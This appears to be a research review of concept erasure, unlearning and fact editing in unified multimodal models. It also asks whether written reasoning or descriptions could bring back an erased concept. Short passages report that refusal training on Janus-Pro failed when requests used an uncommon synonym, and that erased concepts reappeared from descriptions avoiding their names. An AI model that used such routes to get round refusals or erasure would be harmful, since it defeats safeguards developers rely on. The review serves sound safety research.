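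This makes the result less informative about churches. Captions, encyclopedias and questions about photographs all cover churches, so a model has practised drawing, describing and recognising them, and these three abilities may be more closely connected than they are for a made-up word. Aerni and colleagues also did not test recognition, for instance by showing a trained model one of the portraits and asking for the name.

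The researchers did show that the gap can weaken a safeguard. They trained Janus-Pro to refuse, in text, requests for pictures of one kind of thing. It refused much less often when a request used an uncommon expression for the same thing, which it could still draw well. The training had taught the model to refuse without removing the concept. The researchers had taught the model the expression themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common such gaps are in practice.

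### Facts learned by drawing

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this test in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, with 350 invented facts in seven categories. In a typical training example, the prompt asks for a picture of a fictional player's jersey, and only the picture shows that the number is 10. After training on about 25 pictures per fact, the model has to give the number in text. The researchers also trained the models on 10,000 unrelated text questions so that an unfamiliar answer format would not lower the scores.

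They tested BAGEL, GLM-Omni (an in-house model) and SenseNova-U1, which works directly on pixels without a ready-made image encoder.

| Model | Facts drawn correctly | Facts stated correctly in text |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% |
| Guessing | – | 16.0% |

SenseNova-U1 was the only model to beat guessing on average. Its results for jersey numbers show the clearest separation, as it drew 88% correctly but stated none of the 50 correctly. BAGEL's results are harder to interpret because it drew fewer than a third of the facts correctly and may never have learned many of them.

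Li and colleagues then tried to connect the two abilities. They added text questions and answers for half of the invented entities and tested the models on the other half. Average text accuracy rose to 15.4% for BAGEL and 28.0% for SenseNova-U1, but fell to 12.6% for GLM-Omni. Adding examples in which the model draws a picture, examines it and then answers raised the averages to 17.1%, 28.6% and 26.9%, respectively. Some of the missing knowledge was therefore in the models, but they could not use it in their text answers. The gains were uneven, and with 25 test entities per category, each answer changes a category's accuracy by four percentage points.

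Models were usually more likely to state a fact if they had drawn it correctly. After the training with text questions, SenseNova-U1 stated 46% of the facts it drew correctly and 5% of the rest. Differences between the categories could account for much of this link, because shapes and sizes were easy both to draw and to state, while jersey numbers and book titles were easy only to draw.

The models did better still when they drew the entity before answering. Average accuracy rose to 20.6% for BAGEL, 41.1% for GLM-Omni and 34.9% for SenseNova-U1. On jersey numbers, where all three had scored zero, they reached 4%, 36% and 20%. Here the model gets the fact by reading its own picture, so erasing its ability to draw the jersey would cut off that source even if it could still read numbers perfectly. (Two other tests, UniKE and UniSandbox, go from words to pictures.)

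### Removing an association or removing a concept

Research on machine unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, has mostly used models that take images as input but cannot generate them. Researchers disagree about what such a model should forget. *Single Image Unlearning* (2024) targets only recognition, so the model should no longer recognise Donald Trump in a photograph but may still state facts about him. *MMUnlearner* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also explicitly requires the model to keep answering text questions about the person. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the task as removing both the visual and the textual knowledge.

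The first two definitions describe removing an association, the link between what something looks like and what the model knows about it. The third describes removing a whole concept. A model that had lost only the association for churches could not identify a church in a photograph, but it could still write that churches tend to have steeples. A model that had lost the whole concept could neither identify the church nor write about steeples.

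Huo and colleagues' method measures how strongly each weight affects questions about pictures of the target, and how strongly it affects everything the model should keep. It uses a weight for forgetting only if the first effect is at least as large as the second:

(∇L_target)² / (∇L_keep)² ≥ 1

On Qwen2-VL-7B, the edit cut accuracy on image questions about invented people from 55.2% to 44.0%, and accuracy on text questions only from 55.0% to 54.4%. The edit was selective, but the model still answered most of the image questions it could answer before.

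### The GEMMU results

Chew and colleagues found a much larger separation with their benchmark, GEMMU. They tested nine unlearning methods on two models, using 139 real concepts (people, landmarks, car brands and fruit), and kept the test photographs separate from those used for unlearning. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for three of the methods on Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Method | Target concepts, with image | Target concepts, text only | Other concepts, with image | Other concepts, text only |
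|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.82 | 86.32 | 86.69 | 85.25 |
| RMU | 2.48 | 83.91 | 84.34 | 85.28 |
| SCRUB | 3.07 | 41.22 | 84.11 | 87.04 |
| GADiff | 13.91 | 31.10 | 56.70 | 68.09 |

At one chosen layer, RMU pushes the model's internal activations for target examples toward a random vector and holds those for other examples near their original values. The edited model failed almost every question that came with a picture of a target concept, but it lost very little of its ability to discuss the same concepts in text. Chew and colleagues classify RMU and SCRUB as removing associations and GADiff as removing whole concepts. This label understates SCRUB's effect on text, since SCRUB cut this model's text score by more than half. GADiff trains the model away from correct answers about the targets and toward correct answers about everything else, yet it also badly damaged the model's performance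 on other concepts.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the model edited with RMU no longer recognises the targets, but a score of 2.48 is too low to mean only that. A model that could not tell what a picture showed would guess, and guessing on multiple-choice questions would give a higher score. The edited model must be avoiding the correct option or giving unusable answers. It also answers 84% of image questions about other concepts, so some part of the network must still distinguish pictures of the targets from the rest, a form of recognition that its answers don't reveal. If an edited unified model scored far below chance on photographs of churches, that would likewise point to disrupted answers rather than lost recognition.

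As in the training experiments on drawing, recently added knowledge was the easiest to lose. When Chew and colleagues used the same settings to unlearn newly taught and real identities and landmarks, accuracy on the newly taught ones collapsed within the first round, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. The experiments with invented faces and jerseys therefore probably make abilities look easier to separate than they would be for churches.

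### Does forgetting carry over between text and images?

Erasure methods train on one kind of task, so researchers need to know how that training affects other tasks. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this for question answering with their benchmark UNLINK-VL, which covers facts about 250 real entities such as people, landmarks and films. Each question has one version that names the entity ("What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?") and another that shows a photograph instead. They trained models to forget facts using one version and tested them on both.

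The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on the target facts under NPO, the method that caused the most forgetting. NPO makes correct statements about the target less likely.

| Trained to forget with | Text questions | Questions with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Images and text | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Training a model to forget using text alone removed 41.5% of its original accuracy on text questions but only 14.0% on image questions, a gap of 27.4 percentage points. Training on images with text removed 45.3% on image questions and 26.1% on text questions, a gap of 19.2 points. Averaged over four methods, each with and without LoRA, the gap was 21.2 points for text-only training and 12.2 points for training on images with text. Forgetting carried over better from images with text to text questions than from text alone to image questions.

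However, the forgetting was only partial. After the image-and-text training in the table, rewording the questions raised accuracy from 45.2% to 53.8%. Accuracy on related entities that the model should have remembered fell from 80.8% to 66.1%. The questions ask for facts such as a birthplace, so a wrong answer does not show that the model failed to recognise the person.

The direction of transfer may depend on what the model has to forget. For harmful replies, *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern, with forgetting trained on text carrying over to images better than the reverse.

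What a model can recall also depends on whether it learned from images or text. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, taught Gemma-3-4b the names of 100 invented people, either from photographs or from written descriptions. Models trained on photographs could name 62% to 68% of the people from a description, while those trained on descriptions could name only about 35% from a photograph.

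The researchers then made the models forget by retraining them with wrong names. When the retraining used the same kind of input as the original training, either photographs or descriptions, the models forgot the names about equally for both kinds. Switching to the other kind made the forgetting uneven. For example, a model that had learned people from photographs and was retrained on descriptions could no longer match the descriptions to the right names, but it could still name nearly everyone from a photograph.

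This is mildly encouraging for erasure. Unified models learn to recognise churches largely from tasks that involve reading images, and learn to draw them from drawing tasks. If the pattern Wen and colleagues found extends to drawing, an edit trained only on drawing requests would leave most of the model's recognition intact. The experiment doesn't test this, because Gemma-3-4b can't draw.

### What broad tests miss

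UNLINK-VL also shows that a model's POPE score can stay nearly the same when the model loses much of its knowledge about the targets. When Liu and colleagues applied NPO through LoRA, using images and text, accuracy on image questions about the target facts fell from 82.6% to 58.4%, while the POPE score fell only from 88.44 to 87.97. The nearly unchanged POPE scores after Obliviate edited Janus-Pro therefore do not rule out a large loss of knowledge about the targets.

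Testing a model only with direct questions about an erased concept can miss knowledge it still has. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught models about 60 invented people, tried to make them forget five, and then tested in several ways whether the information could still be recovered. With a version of Huo and colleagues' method that changes only language weights, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on direct questions about the five fell from 98.6% to 44.8%, but its accuracy on questions that approached a person through clues such as their relatives rose from 71.1% to 75.6%.

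After the same edit, the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B matched two pieces of evidence about a forgotten person 92.5% of the time, up from 42.5%. This increase may be an artefact of the model becoming more inclined to say "yes". The correct answer to every question was "yes", and the rate also rose for people the model was meant to remember, from 34.1% to 73.6%.

### From removing recognition to removing drawing

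In a unified model, the methods that remove associations could have the opposite of the intended effect. *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) freezes the language model and changes only the image encoder and the projector that connects it to the language model. The corresponding parts of Janus-Pro are SigLIP and its adaptor, which the model doesn't use when it draws from a text prompt. Editing them could stop Janus-Pro from recognising churches without changing its drawings of them.

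That would cleanly separate the two abilities, but it would remove the wrong one. Janus-Pro has no equally convenient place to remove the ability to draw churches, because the parts it uses only for drawing either come after the backbone has processed the prompt or handle image tokens that have already been generated.

The technique might still be useful with the roles reversed. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx, and LoRA adds a trainable term BAx. Wang and colleagues record the layer's inputs on material the model should keep, and find the directions in which these inputs have almost no component. They fix A to those directions and train only B:

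y = Wx + BAx, where Ax ≈ 0 for inputs to be kept

Training B on any data hardly changes the layer's output on the kept material. To remove only the ability to draw churches, a researcher could record the layer's inputs while the model answers questions about photographs of churches, then train B on requests to draw them. This can work only if drawing a church uses directions that reading about and recognising churches do not. That is more likely in Janus-Pro, which has separate encoders for understanding and generating images, than in Chameleon.

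Chew and colleagues derive a formula for how much damage forgetting must do to other knowledge. Let γ be the amount by which the score on the target has to fall, and K the most that this score can change per unit of change in the weights. The weights then have to move by at least γ/K. Suppose that moving them a distance d lowers the score on retained knowledge by at least μd²/2, apart from a possible gain of at most ε₀d. If ε₀ is smaller than μγ/(2K), the loss of retained knowledge is at least

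μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

which is always positive. The result depends on the assumption that every sufficiently large change to the weights harms what the model should keep, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong one. If the retained ability is recognition, the assumption is false for BAGEL, where changes to the generation expert have no effect on answers about a photograph. It is more plausible for Chameleon, whose whole transformer serves both tasks. There, if ε₀ is close to zero, removing twice as much drawing ability would raise the minimum cost to recognition fourfold.

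## Editing a fact in text and checking the picture

Researchers can already change single facts in a language model. If these changes also affected the pictures a unified model makes, an engineer might be able to erase churches by editing only what the model writes about them. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited facts on the text side of three models and found that most of the edits did not show up in the pictures.

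### Making apples blue

Gao and colleagues explain the task with the colour of apples. Given the prompt "The color of the apple is", an unedited model writes "red", and a successfully edited one writes "blue". The researchers then prompt the edited model for a picture of an apple, without mentioning colour, and check whether the apple is blue.

The editing methods change weights in the language model's feed-forward layers, which earlier research identified as a main store of facts. Let k be the vector that enters one of these layers when the model processes the sentence about apples. The editor finds the change r in the layer's output that would make "blue" the next word, then changes the weights by ΔW so that

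ΔW k ≈ r, with ΔW k′ ≈ 0 for vectors k′ that belong to other facts.

The edit therefore aims only at the next word, and no step of the calculation involves a picture.

The benchmark, UniKE, contains 2,971 edits and 5,535 test cases. Of the edits, 964 change an object's colour, material, shape, size or pattern, and each has up to four drawing prompts. The prompts cover the object alone, the object in a realistic setting, the object in a crowded scene, and a product that should inherit the change, such as sauce made from blue tomatoes. The other 2,007 edits change a relation, such as a person's occupation or a motorcycle's manufacturer. For these, the picture has to show evidence of the change, such as a different logo on the motorcycle's fuel tank.

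Gao and colleagues applied three editing methods (MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit) to Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2, which all join a language model to a diffusion transformer. They edited five middle layers of the language model and left the diffusion transformer unchanged. They used a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge whether each picture showed the new fact.

### Most edits stop at the text

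The table shows PMET's results in percent. The last two columns are for a second test, in which the model wrote out its knowledge as text before generating the image.

| Model | New answer in text | Correct picture, drawn directly | New answer in written reasoning | Correct picture, drawn after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.18 | 9.71 | 53.57 | 28.32 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.30 | 18.51 | 53.20 | 19.29 |
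| OmniGen2 | 76.20 | 11.43 | 51.96 | 16.01 |

The paper's abstract compares text success of about 92% with picture accuracy of 18.5%. These figures come from different runs, though the gap is large in both. The 92% is for relation edits to OmniGen2 with AlphaEdit, which showed up in only 13.15% of the pictures. The 18.5% is the best picture accuracy for any model across all edits, from BLIP3o-4B with PMET, where text success was 76.30%.

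Part of the problem is the text edits themselves. Gao and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the model's most likely next token was the first token of the new answer. When they put the object in a realistic setting and asked about the same attribute, text success fell by roughly 70%. Many edits had changed the answer to one sentence without changing what the model wrote about the object more generally. An edit that fails when the wording changes is unlikely to affect the images the model generates.

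The main results may also leave out the harder drawing prompts. The scores for attribute edits are all multiples of 1/959, and 959 is the number of prompts for the object alone. In the test with written reasoning, picture accuracy was 35% to 40% lower on the more complex prompts.

Two missing comparisons make the picture scores harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues give no score for unedited models, which must sometimes draw the target by chance, so the edits may account for less than 18.51%. They also give no score for prompts that state the new fact outright. If a model can't draw a pyramid-shaped football even when asked for one, its failure to draw one after an edit is weak evidence that the edit didn't reach the image generator.

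### Writing the fact down first

In the second test, the researchers first prompted the edited model to recall the relevant fact and describe how the object would look, without giving it the new fact. The model then generated an image from its answer and the original prompt.

Ovis-U1's picture accuracy rose the most, from 9.71% to 28.32%. In one example, after an edit changed the pattern of a peacock's plumage to "floral", Ovis-U1 wrote about flowers, leaves and vines, then drew them on the peacock and on a scarf inspired by it. OmniGen2 did best with AlphaEdit, which raised its accuracy from 11.50% to 17.90%. BLIP3o-4B gained only about one percentage point with each editor, and its results for relation edits did not improve with MEMIT or PMET.

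Even with reasoning, many edits did not show up in the picture. With PMET, each model's written text contained the new answer in just over half of cases, but the pictures were correct much less often. Some facts are hard to draw. Sizes and occupations were the easiest, since a picture can show an ant larger than a shoe or a person in a uniform. Shapes were hard to draw accurately, and a picture rarely shows who created something.

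Gao and colleagues kept the original prompt, so their reasoning scores may also understate how much the written fact could do by itself. *UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight unified models on prompts that require working out what to draw. BAGEL drew the right thing 17.8% of the time when given both its reasoning and the original prompt, and 62.6% when given only the final description from that reasoning.

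### What reaches the image generator

To find out where the edits got lost, Gao and colleagues measured the conditioning signal that the diffusion transformer receives, using 100 cases edited with PMET. They averaged the signal over its tokens and calculated how far its direction had moved from that of the unedited model:

d = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the averaged signals of the edited and unedited models, and d is zero if they point in the same direction. The table also gives the size of the edit's effect on the language model's output, as a fraction of the original output.

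| Model | How the language model passes on the prompt | Relative size of the edit's effect | d, drawn directly | d, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | All text tokens, through a frozen projection | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 64 learned query tokens | 0.527 | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| OmniGen2 | All text tokens, directly | 0.262 | 0.018 | 0.092 |

Reasoning moved the signal furthest in Ovis-U1, which also had the largest gain in picture accuracy. But the last column compares an edited model that wrote out its reasoning with an unedited model that didn't. Any added text would move the signal, even without the new fact. A fairer comparison would have the unedited model write out its reasoning too.

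Averaging the tokens also understates how much the edit changed them. In BLIP3o-4B, individual tokens moved by a mean of 0.139, but their average moved by only 0.031 because the changes partly cancelled out. The diffusion transformer receives the separate tokens, so the larger change reached it. Most of BLIP3o-4B's pictures were still wrong, which suggests that the edit often moved the signal in a direction that had little effect on the picture.

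Gao and colleagues link Ovis-U1's weak signal to its frozen projection, a fixed matrix that reduces 4,096 numbers per token to 1,536. The plain-language summary of *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* describes it as a narrow bridge that filters out most of the edit. If an edit's effect points in a random direction, the projection should keep on average

1,536 / 4,096 = 37.5%

of its squared length. The measured share was 32% to 35% for all three editors, so the edits fared slightly worse than random directions would.

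The projection discards most of the edit, but it is probably not the main reason for the wrong pictures. The edit's effect was already small (0.078) before the projection. A separate measurement after the projection, apparently with a different editor, gave a relative size of 0.077. If the two are comparable, the projection shrinks the rest of the signal about as much as it shrinks the edit. OmniGen2 has no such projection, yet its signal moved by the same 0.018 and its direct picture accuracy was only slightly higher.

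A simpler explanation is that the diffusion transformer has learned from pictures what apples look like, so the word "apple" is enough to make it draw a red one. It had plenty of opportunity to learn this in training. According to Alibaba's *Ovis-U1 Technical Report* (2025), the language model stayed fixed for the last 600,000 training steps while the image-producing part learned to draw and edit pictures. A prompt for a plain apple also doesn't require the language model to recall the colour. Written reasoning makes it recall the colour, and the word "blue" then reaches the diffusion transformer as it would in an ordinary prompt.

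### What this means for erasing a concept

Removing a concept from a model's text answers would therefore probably leave its pictures largely unchanged, at least in models of this kind. A model could write that it does not know what a church looks like and still draw one. To prevent the drawing, an erasure method has to change either the signal that the diffusion transformer receives or how the transformer uses it. The second option is safer because it leaves the model's ability to understand images unchanged.

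However, UniKE replaces facts and does not remove concepts. After the edit, the prompt still contains the word "apple", and the model fails the test if it draws its usual apple. Erasure targets the model's response to the word itself. If a text edit badly disrupted how the language model encodes "church", the diffusion transformer might no longer receive a usable request for one. Erasure is also easier in one respect, since any picture without a church will do, while the edited apple has to be blue. But erasure has to work far more reliably, because an edit that changed only a fifth of the pictures would leave churches in the other four-fifths.

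The closest evidence on removal comes from UNLINK-VL, where forgetting trained on text alone carried over poorly to questions with a photograph. Liu and colleagues tested a method that trains the model to prefer a false answer, which resembles UniKE's edits, and others that only suppress the true answer or teach the model to refuse. None of their models can generate images, so the experiments show only that text-based forgetting can fail to carry over to another kind of input.

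Gao and colleagues report no test of image understanding after UniKE's text edits, even though the edited layers belong to the language model, which also processes photographs. They made the edits one after another in the same model, so accumulated side effects could spoil pictures for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. In the AlphaEdit runs, they had to limit each update to 50% of the size of the layer's existing weights for BLIP3o-4B and 40% for OmniGen2.

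AlphaEdit normally changes only directions that the model's other inputs hardly use. In the BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2 runs, this restriction could leave too little room for the new facts, so Gao and colleagues relaxed it. They think room was short because the same layers process text and supply the conditioning signal for images. The null-space technique described earlier, which might remove drawing while preserving recognition, needs the same kind of unused directions, so it may also run short of them in models where the two tasks share a backbone.

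### Models that share more of their weights

All three models in UniKE keep the image generator separate from the language model. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the same test on a fully shared model such as Chameleon or Liquid, where text edits might affect images more. In Braun and colleagues' V-Lens experiments, the vector for a word at layer 8 of Janus-Pro was enough to determine what the model drew. A text edit that changed this vector could therefore change the picture.

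Sharing weights is probably not enough by itself to carry a change from text to pictures, as Janus-Pro's results with Welsh suggest. Li and colleagues, who cite UniKE, found a similar gap in the reverse direction, even in GLM-Omni, which trains on text and discrete image tokens with a single objective.

Even in GLM-Omni, facts moved between pictures and text mainly when training explicitly linked the two, as a further experiment by Li and colleagues shows. Training on examples that combined drawing, looking and answering had raised the model's text accuracy to about 27%. When the researchers kept these examples but stopped training the model on the image part, accuracy fell to 13.71%, about the level it had reached without the examples.

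*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that colours and shapes did not transfer between recognition and drawing. It also tested whether learning them in one task sped up learning in the other. Its models share attention layers between text and images but have separate feed-forward layers. The researchers took a model that had learned to recognise a colour but never to draw it, and trained it for 2,000 more steps on data that included the colour in both tasks. It learned to draw the colour no faster than a model that had never seen it, and in the same test with shapes it was only slightly faster. However, learning to draw a colour or shape first helped models learn to recognise it.

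This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to remove a model's ability to draw something but keep its ability to recognise it. If an edit really removed the ability to draw a colour, still being able to recognise and name that colour might do little to speed up relearning. But any trace of the drawing ability left in the weights could still make relearning much faster.

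## Written reasoning and descriptions as a way back to an erased concept

Some unified models can write about a picture before they draw it, as BAGEL does in an optional mode. Given "draw a church", it first writes a passage about what the picture should contain, then draws from both the prompt and the passage. This passage might undo an erasure. The model could write that churches are stone buildings with a steeple, arched windows and a cross, and then draw that building, even if the word "church" alone now produces a meadow.

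This can only work if the model can still describe in words what a church looks like, writes a usable description before it generates the image, and has an image-generating part that responds to the description although it no longer responds to the name. There is evidence for each condition, but it comes from different models, and the best evidence on descriptions comes from image generators that cannot write.

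### Does the model still know the concept in words?

A model probably can still write about a common object, such as a church, after its ability to draw that object is erased. EAR and Obliviate train only on drawing requests, and in GEMMU's tests of models that read images, one unlearning method destroyed answers about pictures of a concept but left most text answers intact. Chew and colleagues also found that knowledge from a model's original training is hard to remove because it is deeply entangled with knowledge the model should keep. An engineer who also wanted to remove churches from the model's text would have to target that knowledge deliberately, and would risk damaging other knowledge.

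A model may never have been able to put some concepts into words. Aerni and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could draw film posters that it could not describe accurately. A description also has to single out the concept, and an ordinary paragraph cannot single out one private person's face. Recovery through language is therefore a bigger concern when the erased concept is an object such as a church or bicycle than when it is a person's likeness.

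### UniSandbox: facts taught in text, then requested as pictures

UniSandbox is the most direct test of whether a model can use its verbal knowledge to draw. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present this set of controlled tasks in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* They invented ten characters so that no model could have seen a picture of them. One is Kaelorix, a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers.

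The researchers fine-tuned the language side of each model on 40 text questions and answers per character, with no images. They accepted a training run only if the model could then answer every text question about the character, so a failure to learn those facts can't explain a wrong picture.

They then gave the model a character's name and asked it to draw the character, or the character's favourite fruit or flower. In the other direction, they gave it an attribute, and it had to work out which of two characters fitted and draw a portrait. A separate vision-language model captioned each picture and compared the caption with the correct answer. A portrait counted only if skin colour, hair colour, gender and age were all correct.

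| Model | How the prompt reaches the image-generating part | Correct, starting from the name | Correct, starting from an attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3o | Learned queries | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen-Image | The language model's final vectors for the prompt | 13% | 0% | 8% |
| BAGEL | Attention shared between two experts | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Janus-Pro | One shared backbone | 3% | 5% | 4% |
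| BAGEL, writing first | As above, plus its own written text | 63% | 15% | 44% |

Without written reasoning, all four models mostly failed to draw what they could state in text. Niu and colleagues tested written reasoning only on BAGEL, where it helped a lot, but mainly when the request started from the name. This is the case that matters for erasure, because a user would ask for a church and the model would have to recall what one looks like.

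The differences between architectures are much less certain. The overall scores are consistent with a test of 30 pictures in the first direction and 20 in the second. If those were the numbers, BLIP3o got six pictures right in the first direction and BAGEL got three, a difference that could easily be chance. BAGEL's improvement from three to 19 is too large to be chance.

### Why learned queries may behave differently

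Niu and colleagues nevertheless looked for a reason why BLIP3o might do better. Its language model receives the prompt followed by learned queries, which are extra vectors whose values were fixed in training. The model processes these queries like words, and its outputs at their positions condition the diffusion model. Each query can draw on the prompt and the queries before it, so the model has extra steps to retrieve information after processing the prompt. Qwen-Image lacks these steps because it passes on only the vectors for the prompt.

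To see what the queries contained, the researchers converted the vector at each position into probabilities over words. For the request to draw Kaelorix's favourite fruit, words for the character's attributes, such as "kid" and "male", became prominent in the middle queries. Words for strawberries appeared in the later queries and peaked at the last one. The model seems to have retrieved the character first and then the fruit, much as it would in a written chain of thought.

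UniKE's results are consistent with this. Written reasoning helped the version of BLIP3o that Gao and colleagues tested much less than it helped Ovis-U1, as expected if the queries already retrieve some of the knowledge. This matters for erasure because switching off written reasoning might not stop such a model from using what it has learned. But BLIP3o still got four-fifths of the name requests wrong, so its hidden reasoning is not very effective.

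### What BAGEL's jump from 3% to 51% shows

UniSandbox also has tasks that require reasoning. In 300 arithmetic prompts, the model has to work out how many objects to draw, such as 3 − 2 erasers. In 300 pairs of mapping prompts, made-up rules match two symbols to two objects, sometimes through several steps, and the model has to draw the object that a given symbol stands for. A pair counts as correct only if both pictures are right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

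BAGEL averaged 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale when it drew directly and 0.51 when it wrote out its reasoning first. With written reasoning, its mapping scores rose from zero at all three difficulty levels to 0.75, 0.57 and 0.46. Janus-Pro, BLIP3o and Qwen-Image, tested without written reasoning, scored between 0.02 and 0.05.

Other benchmarks show an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. In *GIR-Bench* (2025), BAGEL's score on numerical reasoning rose from 0.057 to 0.249. In *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), BAGEL's score rose only from 33.6 to 39.7 out of 100. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview went from 59.1 to 66.5 in the same paper, and a system built on Qwen-Image-Edit did not improve significantly.

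In the mapping result, a symbol that means nothing to the image generator leads to the right picture once the model has written out what it stands for. This resembles recovering an erased concept, but the model writes an ordinary name such as "cat", which the image generator still recognizes and which would no longer work after an erasure. Kaelorix's strawberries also depend on an ordinary name that still works. The portraits are a closer match because the model has to turn a name with no picture attached into a list of visible features, but the published scores combine them with the fruit and flowers. A blond boy is also easier to describe in a few words than a church.

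### How much of the text reaches the picture

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) tested which part of the written text helps. They replaced the passage BAGEL writes before drawing and kept the model, its settings and its random seeds fixed. Each of the 215 prompts described something without naming it, and another model scored the pictures from 0 to 2.

| Text given to BAGEL before drawing | Average words | Score |
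|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.87 |
| General advice on photography | 139 | 0.82 |
| BAGEL's own guess at the name | 8 | 1.07 |
| A name with a few details, from another language model | 30 | 1.24 |
| BAGEL's own reasoning | 131 | 1.27 |
| The benchmark's correct description | 37 | 1.51 |

About half of the benefit of BAGEL's reasoning came from a name alone, and that half would be lost if the name had been erased. A few visual details supplied most of the rest, and the length of the reasoning had no effect by itself. The details always came with a name, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would help alone.

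Some details in the passage also carry over to the picture better than others. In 20 test scenes, Xu and colleagues put a colour, a number, a left-right arrangement or the absence of an object only in the passage. Stating the colour raised the share of pictures that got it right by 58 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the number and only 2 for the arrangement. This suggests that describing a church as a set of plain shapes would work poorly, since the shapes have to be in the right places. The word "steeple" could help much more, if the model still responds to it after the erasure.

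The original prompt can also interfere with image generation, which may help explain why BAGEL did so much better in Yang and colleagues' test when it drew from its final description alone. The reasoning was rarely the problem, since it identified the right target 93.4% of the time. Text length was not the problem either, because repeating the final description eight times lowered the score by only 6 points. While drawing, BAGEL still attended to the original prompt, though less than to the final description.

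In an edited model, that prompt would contain the word "church", and the edit has trained the model to avoid generating churches in response to that word. Ordinary written reasoning might therefore fail to bring churches back even when the same description without the word succeeds.

### EMMA: drawing from a description after erasing the name

*EMMA* tests the remaining step, which is drawing an erased concept from a description once its name no longer works. The benchmark covers five erasure methods and 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and seven kinds of harmful content. For each concept, ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions that avoid the name. A dog, for example, becomes a loyal companion that wags its tail and is eager for a walk. The researchers generated 30 images per prompt and used a classifier to look for the concept.

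They report how often the concept was absent. The table converts this to the detection rate and gives the averages for everyday objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD is Gandikota and colleagues' method.

| Erasure method | Prompt with the name | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
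| CA | 83.5% | 74.3% | 78.8% |

After MACE, the model almost never drew the erased objects when prompted with their names, but nearly three in ten pictures generated from long descriptions still showed them. CA and the fifth method, FMN, barely erased objects. The researchers ran FMN on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

*EMMA* concludes that current methods remove concepts only superficially. Its own baseline supports a milder conclusion. The unedited model drew the object from 76.8% of long descriptions, so MACE, UCE and ESD prevented between half and two-thirds of those pictures. The edits did spread beyond the name, but not nearly far enough. If every picture from a long description had a 29.5% chance of showing the object, ten attempts would produce at least one with probability

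1 − 0.705¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

The real chance is probably lower for many objects, because the average mixes descriptions that nearly always work with others that never do.

The baseline matters even more for the other kinds of concept. Unedited Stable Diffusion drew the right celebrity from only 7.5% of long descriptions, so a low rate after erasure is little evidence that the edit worked. For logos, the rate was 15.8% before erasure and 10.5% to 11.5% after MACE, ESD or UCE, so the model could still draw most of the logos it had been able to draw from a description.

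The benchmark did not include unified models. Stable Diffusion cannot write descriptions, so ChatGPT had to supply them. Stable Diffusion also handles long prompts less well than a language model does. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu et al., 2026) compared how newer generators handle informal, loosely worded prompts. On harmless versions of 50 such prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled images or pictures of text 75.5% of the time. Of the unified models, BAGEL did so 4.0% of the time and Janus-Pro never did. The unified models could also handle another set of prompts translated into Chinese, which Stable Diffusion could not. None of these models had been edited to erase a concept, but the results suggest that there may be more ways to recover an erased concept from a unified model, because the model understands more ways of asking for it.

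The most closely related result from edited unified models is more reassuring. Shakibania and colleagues erased nudity, and the erasure largely held up against indirect and optimised prompts. But these were fixed prompts, not descriptions written by the edited model.

### When reasoning might protect the erasure

Written reasoning could also make an erasure work better. Suppose a model has been edited to erase "church", and a user asks for "the building where a village holds its Sunday service". If the model draws directly, it might produce a church, since the prompt lacks the erased word. If it reasons first, it would probably write "church", because identifying the object is much of what BAGEL's reasoning contributes. The edit could then take effect, since the text used to generate the image would include the erased word.

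Reasoning could also lead to a refusal. In Aerni and colleagues' experiment, Janus-Pro was trained to refuse, and its refusals ended the exchange before it generated any image tokens. A model that recognised in its own reasoning that churches were off limits could stop in the same way. But Janus-Pro had learned to refuse particular wordings and did no reasoning beforehand. There appears to be no published test of whether reasoning makes a unified model more likely to refuse. Erasure by itself doesn't teach a model to refuse, so a developer would have to add refusal training separately.

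### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that erases a concept from a unified model and then turns on written reasoning. The published erasures use Janus-Pro, Liquid and Emu3-Gen, while most of the detailed work on written reasoning uses BAGEL.

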